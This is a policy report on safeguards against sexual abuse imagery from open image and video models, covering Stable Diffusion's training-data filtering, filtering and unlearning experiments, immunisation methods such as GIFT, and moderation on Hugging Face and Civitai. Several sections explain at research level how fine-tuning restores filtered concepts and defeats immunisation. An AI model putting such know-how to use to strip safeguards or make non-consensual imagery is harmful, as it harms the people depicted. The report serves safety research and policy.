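Anyone who has the weights can remove a filter that came with them, so a shipped filter mainly helps people who don't want to see sexual pictures. Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families, also notes in its product review *Stable Diffusion* that Stability AI updated the model in July 2023 to stop it producing some of the most objectionable content, but people who built applications on it could keep using older versions.

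### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Training-data filtering changes the weights themselves, unlike a licence or a shipped filter, so the user has nothing to switch off. The developer runs a classifier over the training set to score each picture by how likely it is to be NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or graphic content, lawful or not), then discards those that score above some threshold. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies should be poor at drawing them.

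Stability AI's releases come close to a natural experiment. The company trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion, released between August and October 2022, on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures that included much pornography and, as a researcher later found, some images of child abuse. For version 2, released in November 2022, it removed adult content using a filter from LAION, the non-profit that compiled the collection. A larger model, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched for variants of all three on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned to make NSFW content. The first two rows below are their figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

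| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of NSFW variants to other variants | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| NSFW share of all variants | 33% | 17% | 41% |

The fall in NSFW variants from 37,075 to 186 overstates the effect of filtering, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. Ordinary variants fell about 81-fold, from 75,700 to 930. If NSFW variants had fallen in the same proportion, version 2 would have had about 460 of them. Only the further drop from 460 to 186, about 60%, reflects a change in what people adapted the model to do.

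This calculation may give the filter too little credit, because the filter was one reason people disliked version 2. A Reddit user wrote that the community had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content", and another complained that it was "heavily censored". Users also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues quote these posts as illustrations, and acknowledge that changes to the model's architecture may also have contributed. A handful of posts can't show how many people left for each reason. The filter probably cut the number of NSFW variants by somewhere between 60%, if it played no part in version 2's general unpopularity, and more than 99%, if it caused all of it.

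The contrast is even greater for finished images. A search on three terms returned 128 NSFW images for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. But there is no matching count of ordinary images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to version 2's unpopularity.

Neither count measures abuse, because many NSFW variants make lawful pictures of people who don't exist. Version 1 also remained available, so anyone who found version 2 useless for making nudes could keep using version 1. Stability AI may therefore have prevented a lot of abuse of version 2 without reducing total abuse much.

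Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI reacted to the backlash by training on NSFW content again. Their evidence is mostly the rebound in NSFW use, because SDXL's technical report gives no details about such content in the training data. This matters for the case for trusting a community because, if they are right, the model's users shaped its safety by pushing the developer to drop a safeguard. Most of them may have wanted nothing illegal, but the developer of an open model depends on people choosing to build on it, and a rival that filters less can win them over.

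### What filtering does in a controlled test

Stable Diffusion's three generations differed in many ways besides their training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image model seven times and changing only the training pictures. The training sets ranged from 100,000 to over 8 million pictures. A classifier covering nine kinds of content, from nudity to weapons, flagged between 0% and 9.6% of each set as unsafe. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, nine tenths of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

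At the largest scale, 16.6% of the pictures the model produced were unsafe when the training set contained no unsafe pictures. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training set was unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. Nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to the training data. About 1% of the pictures from harmless prompts were unsafe whatever the training set, and filtering didn't lower standard measures of picture quality. This evidence suggests that filtering has little downside for a developer, except for losing users who wanted the filtered content.

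The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Two of the models learned from the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of one training set and 9.6% of a smaller one. Of the first model's output, 20.6% was unsafe, compared with 26.2% of the second's. Removing a given fraction of the unsafe pictures should therefore help about as much in a set of 8 million as in a set of 1 million, though nobody knows whether this holds for the billions of pictures used to train commercial models.

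Filtering the training data never brought unsafe output close to zero. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, 13.6% of the resulting model's output was still unsafe. They think the model combines elements of individually harmless pictures into something unsafe. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the four classifiers' estimates of how much output was unsafe differed by a factor of about two, though all four ranked the full-scale models in the same order.

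Fine-tuning the filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe raised its unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%, the most worrying result for an open developer. The model was still safer than the unfiltered models after the same fine-tuning, and part of the increase may reflect more realistic pictures, which classifiers flag more often. But the people who adapt open models mostly want better-looking pictures, so they can weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

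Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the open Flux image models and supplied computing power for the study. The company therefore has a stake in how much people expect from training-data filtering, although the results do not make open models look especially good.

### Whether a filtered concept can come back

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines the most serious case of someone trying to restore a filtered ability. Such a deliberate attempt is a harder test of filtering than a user's effort to get better landscapes. Removing known abuse images from a training set isn't enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. The developer has to remove one or the other. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children,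 since "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

None of more than 20 automatic methods found every picture that showed a child. The best detected 94% of them, and it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't show a child. In a training set of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, missing 6% of those would leave over eight million in the set.

The researchers then trained models from scratch with and without the filter. They couldn't lawfully or ethically test them on abuse images, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a person would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

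1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

and the measure is the smallest *n* that brings this to 95%. For the filtered models it was 12 with one training set and 9 with another, which implies that roughly one attempt in four succeeded. The filter did have some effect. Raters were much less sure that the pictures showed a child, and the people in them looked at least six years older. But a safeguard that gives way within a dozen attempts is a weak one, even for a hosted service.

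Fine-tuning removed most of filtering's remaining effect. Afterwards, the filtered models needed one more attempt than the unfiltered ones with the first training set and no more with the second. Filtering also did not significantly affect how well a model could learn one particular person's face, though only five raters, all internal to the project, judged those pictures.

Perfectly filtering the training data can stop someone who only types prompts from generating what the developer left out, but someone with the weights can still teach it to the model. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion was trained, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

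More drastically, an earlier research team trained a model without any pictures of people, and afterwards could not get it to draw them. Few users would want such a model. Even the narrower filter had side effects. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and mothers came out looking older.

Glasses are simpler to add to a picture than anything in an abuse image, and the models in these experiments were small. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that results for real abuse material might differ. They expect larger models to produce the forbidden combination more easily, which is plausible, but nobody can lawfully test this directly.

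Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". Kamachee and colleagues cite this work but still recommend filtering, mostly because the two groups disagree about what a safeguard is for. Creţu and colleagues want adapting a model to take about as much effort as training one from scratch, because people who seek images of child abuse are determined and may pool their resources. Kamachee and colleagues would accept a safeguard that only makes misuse harder, since many of those who make fake nudes of others are minors with little skill. They compare the problem to online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the copies stayed online.

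The piracy comparison reasonably supports friction in general, but it supports training-data filtering less strongly. Once one person has restored the missing ability and uploaded the modified model, everyone else only needs to find the file. Filtering can therefore provide a good deal of protection if model-sharing sites remove such files, but much less if they don't.

### Removing an ability after training

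A developer that has already trained a model on sexual content can try to suppress what it learned through machine unlearning. *eval-unlearn* (2026) reports a common division into methods that adjust the weights gradually through further training, methods that calculate a single change to the weights, and methods that steer the model while it runs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so once someone downloads the model, steering offers no more protection than a filter shipped with it.

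Methods that change the weights often fail even when nobody attacks the model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes tests in which nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures still contained a concept that the model had supposedly unlearned, although the prompts were not designed to get around the unlearning. The model starts each picture from a random pattern, and the unlearning worked for some patterns but not others. A developer that tried only a few prompts might easily conclude, wrongly, that the concept was gone.

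Resistance to fine-tuning is a more ambitious goal, known as immunisation. One of the better-known attempts is that of Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*. Their method alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses harmless pictures and reduces the model's usual error, which preserves its ordinary abilities. The other uses examples of the unwanted content and minimises

−(error on unwanted pictures) + *β* × (distance of the model's internal signals from random noise)

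Because of the minus sign, reducing this quantity makes the model worse at generating the unwanted pictures. That alone could leave the underlying knowledge intact, and later fine-tuning might recover it. The second term therefore scrambles the internal signals that the unwanted pictures produce, and *β* sets the weight of this term.

Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT, an immunisation method, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the result on explicit pictures for up to 2,500 steps. When prompted for explicit content, the model produced noise or failed pictures, but it could still learn a harmless subject. An open developer would want this result because it leaves the model useful to everyone else. In the same test, an ordinary unlearning method quickly failed. An earlier immunisation method resisted the fine-tuning but also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless things.

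However, this is an early result. Abdalla and colleagues used only 40 explicit pictures, half for the defence and half for the attack. They treated one concept at a time, whereas a developer would want to block several. They warn that future techniques might get around the defence, and that quality may suffer for safe pictures that resemble unsafe ones. Painters of nudes would probably be affected. The method also needs representative examples of what it is meant to block, which is a serious obstacle for child abuse images because most developers cannot legally possess them.

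Later work gives reason to take that warning seriously. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four immunisation methods, not including GIFT, lost much or all of their protection when the fine-tuning differed from what the defender had expected. Developers cannot change the protection in weights they have already published, while users can keep trying new ways to fine-tune them.

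### What developers of open video models report

Kamachee and colleagues searched for safeguards against sexual abuse in the technical reports and licences of the ten general-purpose open video models that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They also wrote to the developers of all ten and received one brief reply. To see which models people used for NSFW content, they counted search results on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models. Each percentage below is a model's share of the results for all ten.

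| Model | NSFW training data filtered? | Tested for sexual output? | Licence mentions NCII? | Reddit: share of NSFW / ordinary results | Civitai and archive: share of NSFW / ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No mention | No | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | Yes | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | Yes | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% |
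| LTX-Video | No mention | No mention | No | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | No mention | No | 0% / 5% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| CogVideoX | By email only | By email only | No | 0.6% / 8% | 0.7% / 0.8% |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | No mention | Yes | 2% / 8% | 4% / 6% |
| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | No mention | Yes | 5% / 10% | No data |
| Cosmos | No mention | Yes | Yes | 0.1% / 6% | 3% / 4% |
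| Mochi 1 | No mention | No mention | No | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% |

Only two of the ten had published anything about a technical safeguard against sexual content. Alibaba's report on Wan has a sentence about filtering the training data by NSFW score, and the report on Cosmos describes deliberate attempts to produce sexual content and CSAM. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had also filtered and tested, but didn't say how. No developer mentioned unlearning or protection against fine-tuning. The most common measure, and the easiest to ignore, was a clause in the licence, which five of the models had.

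A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have built some. Kamachee and colleagues read only English documents, and several of the companies are Chinese. Developers also have a reason to say little, because describing safeguards invites criticism of them. But outsiders can't give a developer credit for work they can't check.

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion dominate the NSFW results on Reddit, and Wan dominates them on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues say that people use these two models, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for NSFW content, but their figures clearly support this only for Wan. HunyuanVideo has a larger share of NSFW results than of ordinary ones only in a separate count of finished videos, and LTX-Video does only in the counts of models on Civitai and the archive. Much of Wan's lead comes from its general popularity. In the count of finished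 videos on Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the NSFW ones and 91% of the rest. The counts include lawful content. The researchers couldn't search for abuse itself, so they treat the counts as a rough guide to where it occurs.

Filtering the training data may not be enough to keep a model from being used for NSFW content. Alibaba reported filtering all of the training data for Wan, but the model still became the favourite for NSFW video. The company may have set a lenient threshold, or users may have restored through fine-tuning whatever the filter removed. Without the threshold or the share of videos discarded, outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether the filter was very strict or removed almost nothing. Alibaba didn't answer the researchers' questions.

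Some indirect evidence suggests that developers of image models have been filtering sexual content. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 open image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year overall, but the share showing nudity stayed flat. They read this as a sign that developers filter NSFW material and pay less attention to other unsafe content, such as hate and self-harm. Better models draw everything more convincingly, so the flat share for nudity does suggest that something kept it from rising.

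These tests examined each model as its developer released it, but people usually abuse modified versions. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to make NCII, mostly of women. A base model can do well on a nudity test and still be an excellent starting point for such a variant.

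### Testing and staged release

A safety test that only sends prompts and inspects the results covers what the user of a hosted service can do. A person with the weights can fine-tune the model first, so a realistic test of an open model has to include fine-tuning by someone who is trying to misuse it. None of the ten video developers mentioned such a test. Kamachee and colleagues point to an exception among text models, where researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned an open-weight model in 2025 to estimate the worst that others might do with it. A developer could run a similar test for sexual images of adults by measuring how much fine-tuning a model needs before it produces them. The developer would then know whether its filtering or unlearning had any effect before it published the weights.

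Who does the testing also matters, because enthusiasts trying out a new tool are a poor substitute for people whose job is to find its flaws. OpenAI used an independent team to test DALL·E 2. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to thousands of testers, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that any of them checked whether it could make NCII, and the company published no such tests of its own.

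Staged release gives a developer time to act on test results before publishing the weights. The developer first offers the model through its own service, perhaps with hosted fine-tuning. During this trial, it can retrain the model or apply unlearning in response to what people try to make. It publishes the weights once it is satisfied. Stability AI's limited release in August 2022 was a much weaker version because researchers received the weights.

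None of the ten video developers reported a staged release. Staging a release delays publication and requires servers, staff and a system for reviewing what users do, which is a heavier burden for a university group than for Alibaba or Nvidia. A trial also can't show what people will do after it ends, since those who plan to misuse the model have good reason to wait until they can download it.

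## How model-sharing sites and volunteers police open models

People who adapt a published model often share the result on a model-sharing site. The site can refuse the file, label it, delete it or make it harder to find, so it has some of the control that the developer gave up. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose site, held over 300,000 model repositories (pages that store a model's files) by August 2023, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). Civitai, which opened in late 2022 and specialises in image models, had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month but reportedly fewer than ten employees.

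### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

Models are harder to moderate than pictures because a moderator can usually judge a picture by looking at it, but can't tell what a model will draw by looking at its file of weights. Gorwa and Veale, who study internet platforms and technology law, attribute this difficulty to the fact that a model is a tool that can also contain content.

Models memorise some of their training data. Researchers have shown, for example, that the text model GPT-J can reproduce at least 1% of its training text. Gorwa and Veale compare this to a compressed file. If anyone can easily extract an illegal picture from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting the picture. But a model can also combine things it learned separately, such as a person's voice and words the person never said, so even a moderator who had the whole training set couldn't list everything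 the model might produce.

A model-sharing site can't see what people make with a model after downloading it. The same adapter that reproduces an actress's face could be used for fan art or for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A site can judge an uploaded model by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. Gorwa and Veale liken these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check because the title and description are on the page, but the uploader writes both and can leave out the real purpose. Staff learn about actual misuse only if somebody tells them. To judge what a model could do, they would have to test it, and even Stable Diffusion would fail a strict version of that test, since people can adapt it to make almost anything.

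GitHub, a site for sharing software, mostly judges intent. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy forbids projects that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that encourage making them, and moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed. This catches careless uploaders, but it depends on enforcement. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of a program that made fake nude images from photographs of women, after users flagged them, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies there in autumn 2023.

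### Who acts, and on what signal

Much of the moderation on these sites starts with the uploader. On Hugging Face, uploaders can mark a model "not for all audiences" in its model card, the page that describes it. Visitors then see a warning that they can click past, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Staff sometimes ask uploaders to add the label. In *Add not-for-all-audiences tag*, for example, staff member davanstrien publicly requested it for a repository. The label helps visitors avoid unwelcome content, but it doesn't protect people whose faces the model has learned to generate.

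Under Civitai's 2023 rules, if an uploader tagged a model as depicting a real person or a minor, a human moderator checked new images from that model before they appeared on the site. Gorwa and Veale thought it unlikely that anyone deliberately making child sexual abuse material would choose a tag that triggered review.

Uploaders can also gate a download by asking visitors for contact details, but Gorwa and Veale suggest that this may be "friction theatre" because the sites don't verify those details. Meta gated its text model Llama 2 more strictly by giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. A hobbyist may have neither the staff to do this nor a reason to care who gets the model.

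Hugging Face's rules also forbid content that breaches an applicable licence. In 2023 the company used this rule to take down a model that could make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which banned political uses, and the company later said that the rights-holder had asked for the removal. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a site should enforce whatever conditions a programmer writes. Enforcing such a rule might help against abuse, but in this case the company removed what many countries would consider legitimate satire.

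Users can also report files. On Hugging Face, reporting a comment alerts the moderation team, but reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. A public discussion suits a complaint about a misleading description, but a woman who reports an adapter made from her photographs may draw attention to the file. She can email the company instead if she knows the address.

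The public discussion is deliberate policy. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face encouraged users and uploaders to settle conflicts in the open and promised to intervene "only when necessary". Under the current policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, staff who act on a report can ask the uploader for changes, lower the file's ranking, add the adult label, disable access, or suspend or close the account.

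Reporting works only if people report models and staff follow up. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a model that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months and was for making sexual content with a teenage actress's likeness. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the team was always working to identify such content and asked for reports, but did not answer when asked whether the company searched for it proactively. After Transformer sent a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the uploaders, so they could post again. Gorwa and Veale had noticed a similar reluctance at Civitai to remove users as well as their files.

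People can also ask a site to remove a model that depicts or imitates them. Hugging Face's policy forbids content that violates a third party's privacy, which gives them grounds for a complaint. In an early case at Civitai, an artist objected to a model that copied his style, and the company responded by emailing him to announce a contest for the best imitation. Copying a style differs from creating a sexual likeness, but the response shows how little weight a site could give an objection when it felt no obligation to act.

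Spaces run models on Hugging Face's own service, so the company can't use the excuse that it doesn't see how people use them. It could require Spaces to check prompts and finished pictures, as other hosts do. In July 2026, AI Forensics's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported signs of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces audited. Two days later, a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what review Hugging Face had applied before an image-editing Space became public.

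### GPT-4chan

The best-documented case of a community objecting to a model is that of GPT-4chan, a text model. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it by fine-tuning GPT-J on over 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and extremism. Bots using the model then posted more than 30,000 messages on the board while posing as people. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser.

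The objections began the same day. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, alerted a Hugging Face staff member on Twitter. Another user, KCramer, asked in *Decision to Post*, on the model's discussion page, why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. KCramer also tested the browser version with four harmless tweets and got offensive text in three of the four trials. Oakden-Rayner proposed copying medical research, where people who want sensitive data must describe their project and sign an agreement.

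Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-J or the older GPT-2. This argument from marginal risk has some force, since both models were freely available. The Gradient replied that a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves an abuser much of the work.

Three days after the release, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the discussion and called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company would keep the model. Its description warned of its faults, and staff had turned off the browser version to make it harder to use. Delangue also thought researchers might learn from the model, partly because it had beaten better-known models on a test of truthfulness. The Gradient later argued that this result meant little, because all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part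 of the test. A site that weighs a model's research value against its dangers therefore needs people who can assess such claims quickly.

Several dissatisfied users pointed out that turning off the browser version did nothing about automated posting, which required only the weights, and that people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times. They wanted Hugging Face to block downloads until it finished the gate it was building for risky models. The company rushed to release the gate, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards stopped all downloads of the model.

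In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, offered to accept warnings or registration if access was restored. Staff replied that they had tried to balance open research, the spread of hateful content and cooperation with him, but that working out a solution together had taken too long and concern about the hateful content outweighed the value to research. They then blocked the model indefinitely because they could find no licence or gate that "would ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes", a reason that would apply to almost any gated download.

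All this happened before Hugging Face had a policy for such cases. The company published a fuller content policy in August 2022, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback, and it didn't add rules covering them until June 2023. Staff admitted that Kilcher had contacted them weeks before the release and that they should have asked him to wait.

The community spotted the problem, tested the model and changed the company's decision by protesting. But people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block, and other users had posted copies elsewhere, linking to some in the same discussions. Oakden-Rayner received a wave of transphobic abuse for speaking out. The conditions were also unusually favourable to moderation, because the uploader was well known, had advertised what the model did and was willing to negotiate. Hundreds of researchers are unlikely to join the discussion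 of an anonymously uploaded adapter that generates a private person's face.

### What the two sites forbid now

Hugging Face and Civitai both forbid NCII and CSAM, but their rules on depicting real people differ. The table draws on Hugging Face's policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* and *Hugging Face Content Policy*. For Civitai, it uses the site's own account of its controls, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), along with its 2023 rules and press reports of its 2025 changes.

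| Subject | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Bans sexual content that people use for harassment or create without explicit consent | Bans models designed to produce a real person's likeness, sexual or not |
| Minors | Bans underage nudity and all sexual content involving minors; uploaders must reduce the risk that others use a file to make CSAM | Bans CSAM, including cartoons; scans uploaded and generated content for it |
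| Lawful adult content | Provides a label and a warning that visitors can click past | Allows much of it, but bans depictions of incest and some fetishes |

Hugging Face's rule for models of real people depends on consent, which nobody can determine from the weights. An adapter named after an actress and shown with explicit samples is easy to judge, but if the uploader gives the same adapter a neutral name and ordinary portraits, staff have little evidence of a violation. Civitai's rule requires its staff to decide only whether the person is real, and the site runs software that looks for celebrities and other known people. This software may well miss an uploader's classmate or former partner. Civitai's broader ban also affects satirists and people who would consent to a model of themselves.

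Civitai's earlier rule was narrower and left a large gap. In 2023 the site prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and wanted them dressed as if for a conservative high school. But the rule applied to images, so a model of a real person could stay on the site if its sample images complied. A user could download an adapter for generating images of an actress, combine it with another model from the site that specialised in pornography, and make the prohibited images at home.

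Tagging an adapter as a real person led to review of new images on Civitai, but not of images made with the adapter elsewhere. A November 2023 change to the terms extended the content rules to images that users generated on the site without posting them, but left this gap open. Civitai even let users offer payments, called bounties, for models of particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) documented a huge rise in easily available models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai closed the gap in May 2025 by banning such models, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

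The newest part of Hugging Face's policy requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimise the risk that others will use the file to make child sexual exploitation material. This addresses what a model can do as well as what its page shows. The policy doesn't define "appropriate", and because fine-tuning can undo even careful filtering of training data, a hobbyist may have no effective step to take. It is also unclear whom the duty covers. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says it applies to all account holders, while ConductAtlas describes it in its index as a rule for Australian users.

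### Volunteers and companies under pressure

Companies do much of what people call community moderation, although Mostaque was talking about developers and enthusiasts when he argued that the community would curb abuse. Gorwa and Veale distinguish moderation by active community members, usually volunteers, from moderation by paid staff or contractors. Model-sharing sites combine the two. Hugging Face's staff argue their decisions on public pages, and Civitai's early policies grew partly out of suggestions on Reddit.

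Some users made useful suggestions. In January 2023 they urged Civitai to publish a privacy policy and a form for copyright complaints, and the company's account called the form a "solid idea". A user of a larger Stable Diffusion forum complained about models of "underage looking girls" and wanted to leave the site. Civitai introduced much fuller rules that summer. The complaints may have helped, but the company was probably also thinking of investors. It raised $5 million that year.

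Other users resisted. When Civitai began enforcing the new rules, its forum filled with complaints about removals. One user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before the site could delete them. In April 2024 the company helped users who worried about losing models by launching a private storage feature, which it advertised as a way to keep a file even after it was deleted from the site. The enthusiasts who know most about these models could be the best moderators, but they also lose something whenever a site removes one.

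Civitai's largest volunteer scheme avoids much of this conflict. Since May 2025, users have played a moderation game in which they help rate how explicit images are, and the company says they submit millions of ratings a month. Their answers correct its automated classifier and show where its policies are unclear. Volunteers suit this task because many people can tell a nude from a swimsuit picture, and one person's error matters little if others rate the same image. But they rate images rather than the models that made them, and they can't tell from a realistic nude whether the woman exists, let alone whether she consented. The scheme therefore does more to help adults and children see suitable pictures than to protect the people shown in them.

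The companies took the tougher measures, usually after outside pressure. In December 2023 Civitai stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, and added a safeguard against sexual images of minors. It made these changes on the day 404 Media published an investigation of the site, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about its compliance with Australian law. It must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million under the Online Safety Act.

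Despite the timing, the companies might have acted without outside pressure. Civitai had also joined voluntary child-safety commitments, and it was one of the first two companies whose progress Thorn reviewed publicly, in its *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*. But a company that acts under pressure tends to fix whatever its critics are complaining about. Journalists can find a famous actress's name in a list of files, and regulators can demand action on CSAM. A private person whose face is in an unlabelled adapter has nobody to press her case unless she discovers the file herself.

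Gorwa and Veale would give outsiders a more regular role through standard "evidence packs", forms that set out what a complainant should submit to show that a model can cause a particular kind of harm or that someone has misused it. They also want sites to search model descriptions for warning signs and hire staff to look for dangerous models. A form would help a researcher who has tested a model and wants the site to act. It could burden a victim, who may have only a fake picture and not know which model made it, so staff would still have to do much of the investigation.

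## What measurements show about community moderation

Civitai and Hugging Face give every model a public page, and software can collect those pages in bulk, so researchers know a good deal about what the two sites offer. They know less about what users ask for and very little about what users make, because most of that happens on private computers. Researchers can use counts of models to judge how well the sites and their communities enforce their own rules, but not to measure how many abusive pictures or victims there are.

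### Models of real people

By the end of 2024, Civitai offered 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Hawkins and colleagues, who collected the pages, found that 80% of these models were LoRA adapters. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one online video advertised training in 15 minutes. Uploaders applied the "celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,100 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

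Uploaders can omit or misuse tags, so tags are a weak basis for a count. Two other teams used Civitai's own marker for models of real people. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, found it on 13,516 of 87,042 models in mid-December 2023. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found it on 33,804 adapters in a collection of 231,252 models in January 2025. The later figure is close to the count of celebrity tags, so both counts seem roughly right, though both could miss the same unlabelled models.

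Despite moderation, the number of marked models on Civitai grew two and a half times in 13 months, while their share of the site fell from 15.5% to 14.6%. The huge rise that Hawkins and colleagues describe was real, but these models grew no faster than everything else on the site.

Few uploaders openly advertised a sexual purpose. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% carried "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". Civitai already banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid those words. Some were explicit anyway, including one who wrote that an adapter depicting an adult performer was trained on sexual pictures and tended to produce them. The tags can't show how many models were intended for NCII, and Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images to find out.

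To compare the two sites, they searched each for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped little-used models and judged the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. The table shows how many depicted a real person.

| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
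| Both | 197 of 5,158 (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) |

These add up to 2,081 models, although the paper's breakdown by gender totals 2,083. On either count, 96% depicted women. None of the model cards the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent. Flux came out in August 2024 and quickly became a favourite for making such models. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted a real person.

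Hugging Face's much lower share is poor evidence of better moderation. The researchers' Civitai sample included only LoRA adapters, the usual format for a model of one person, whereas their Hugging Face sample also included full models. Uploaders also had little reason to use Hugging Face while Civitai accepted such models. After Civitai banned them in May 2025, thousands appeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

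It is unclear whether the 197 models broke Hugging Face's rules, and a moderator applying those rules would face the same doubt. Hawkins and colleagues thought that all the models probably did, because the policy prohibited "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". However, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people.

Will Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google competes with open image models. But the counts come from public pages, and two independent teams got similar totals for Civitai.

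Keyword searches give vaguer results. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on the two sites that matched words they associate with AI-generated NCII or CSAM. One of those words was "realistic", which would also fit many lawful models, and they acknowledge that a match doesn't confirm a model's purpose.

### Whether abusive models win attention

Wei and colleagues used Civitai's public figures on downloads, favourites and tips to check whether abusive models were unpopular, as one would expect if users disapproved of them. The results for sexual models were the opposite of those for models of real people.

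| Average per model | Marked NSFW | Not marked NSFW | Real person | Not a real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
| Tips, in Civitai's currency | 70 | 37 | 7 | 45 |
| Images posted | 36 | 24 | 11 | 28 |

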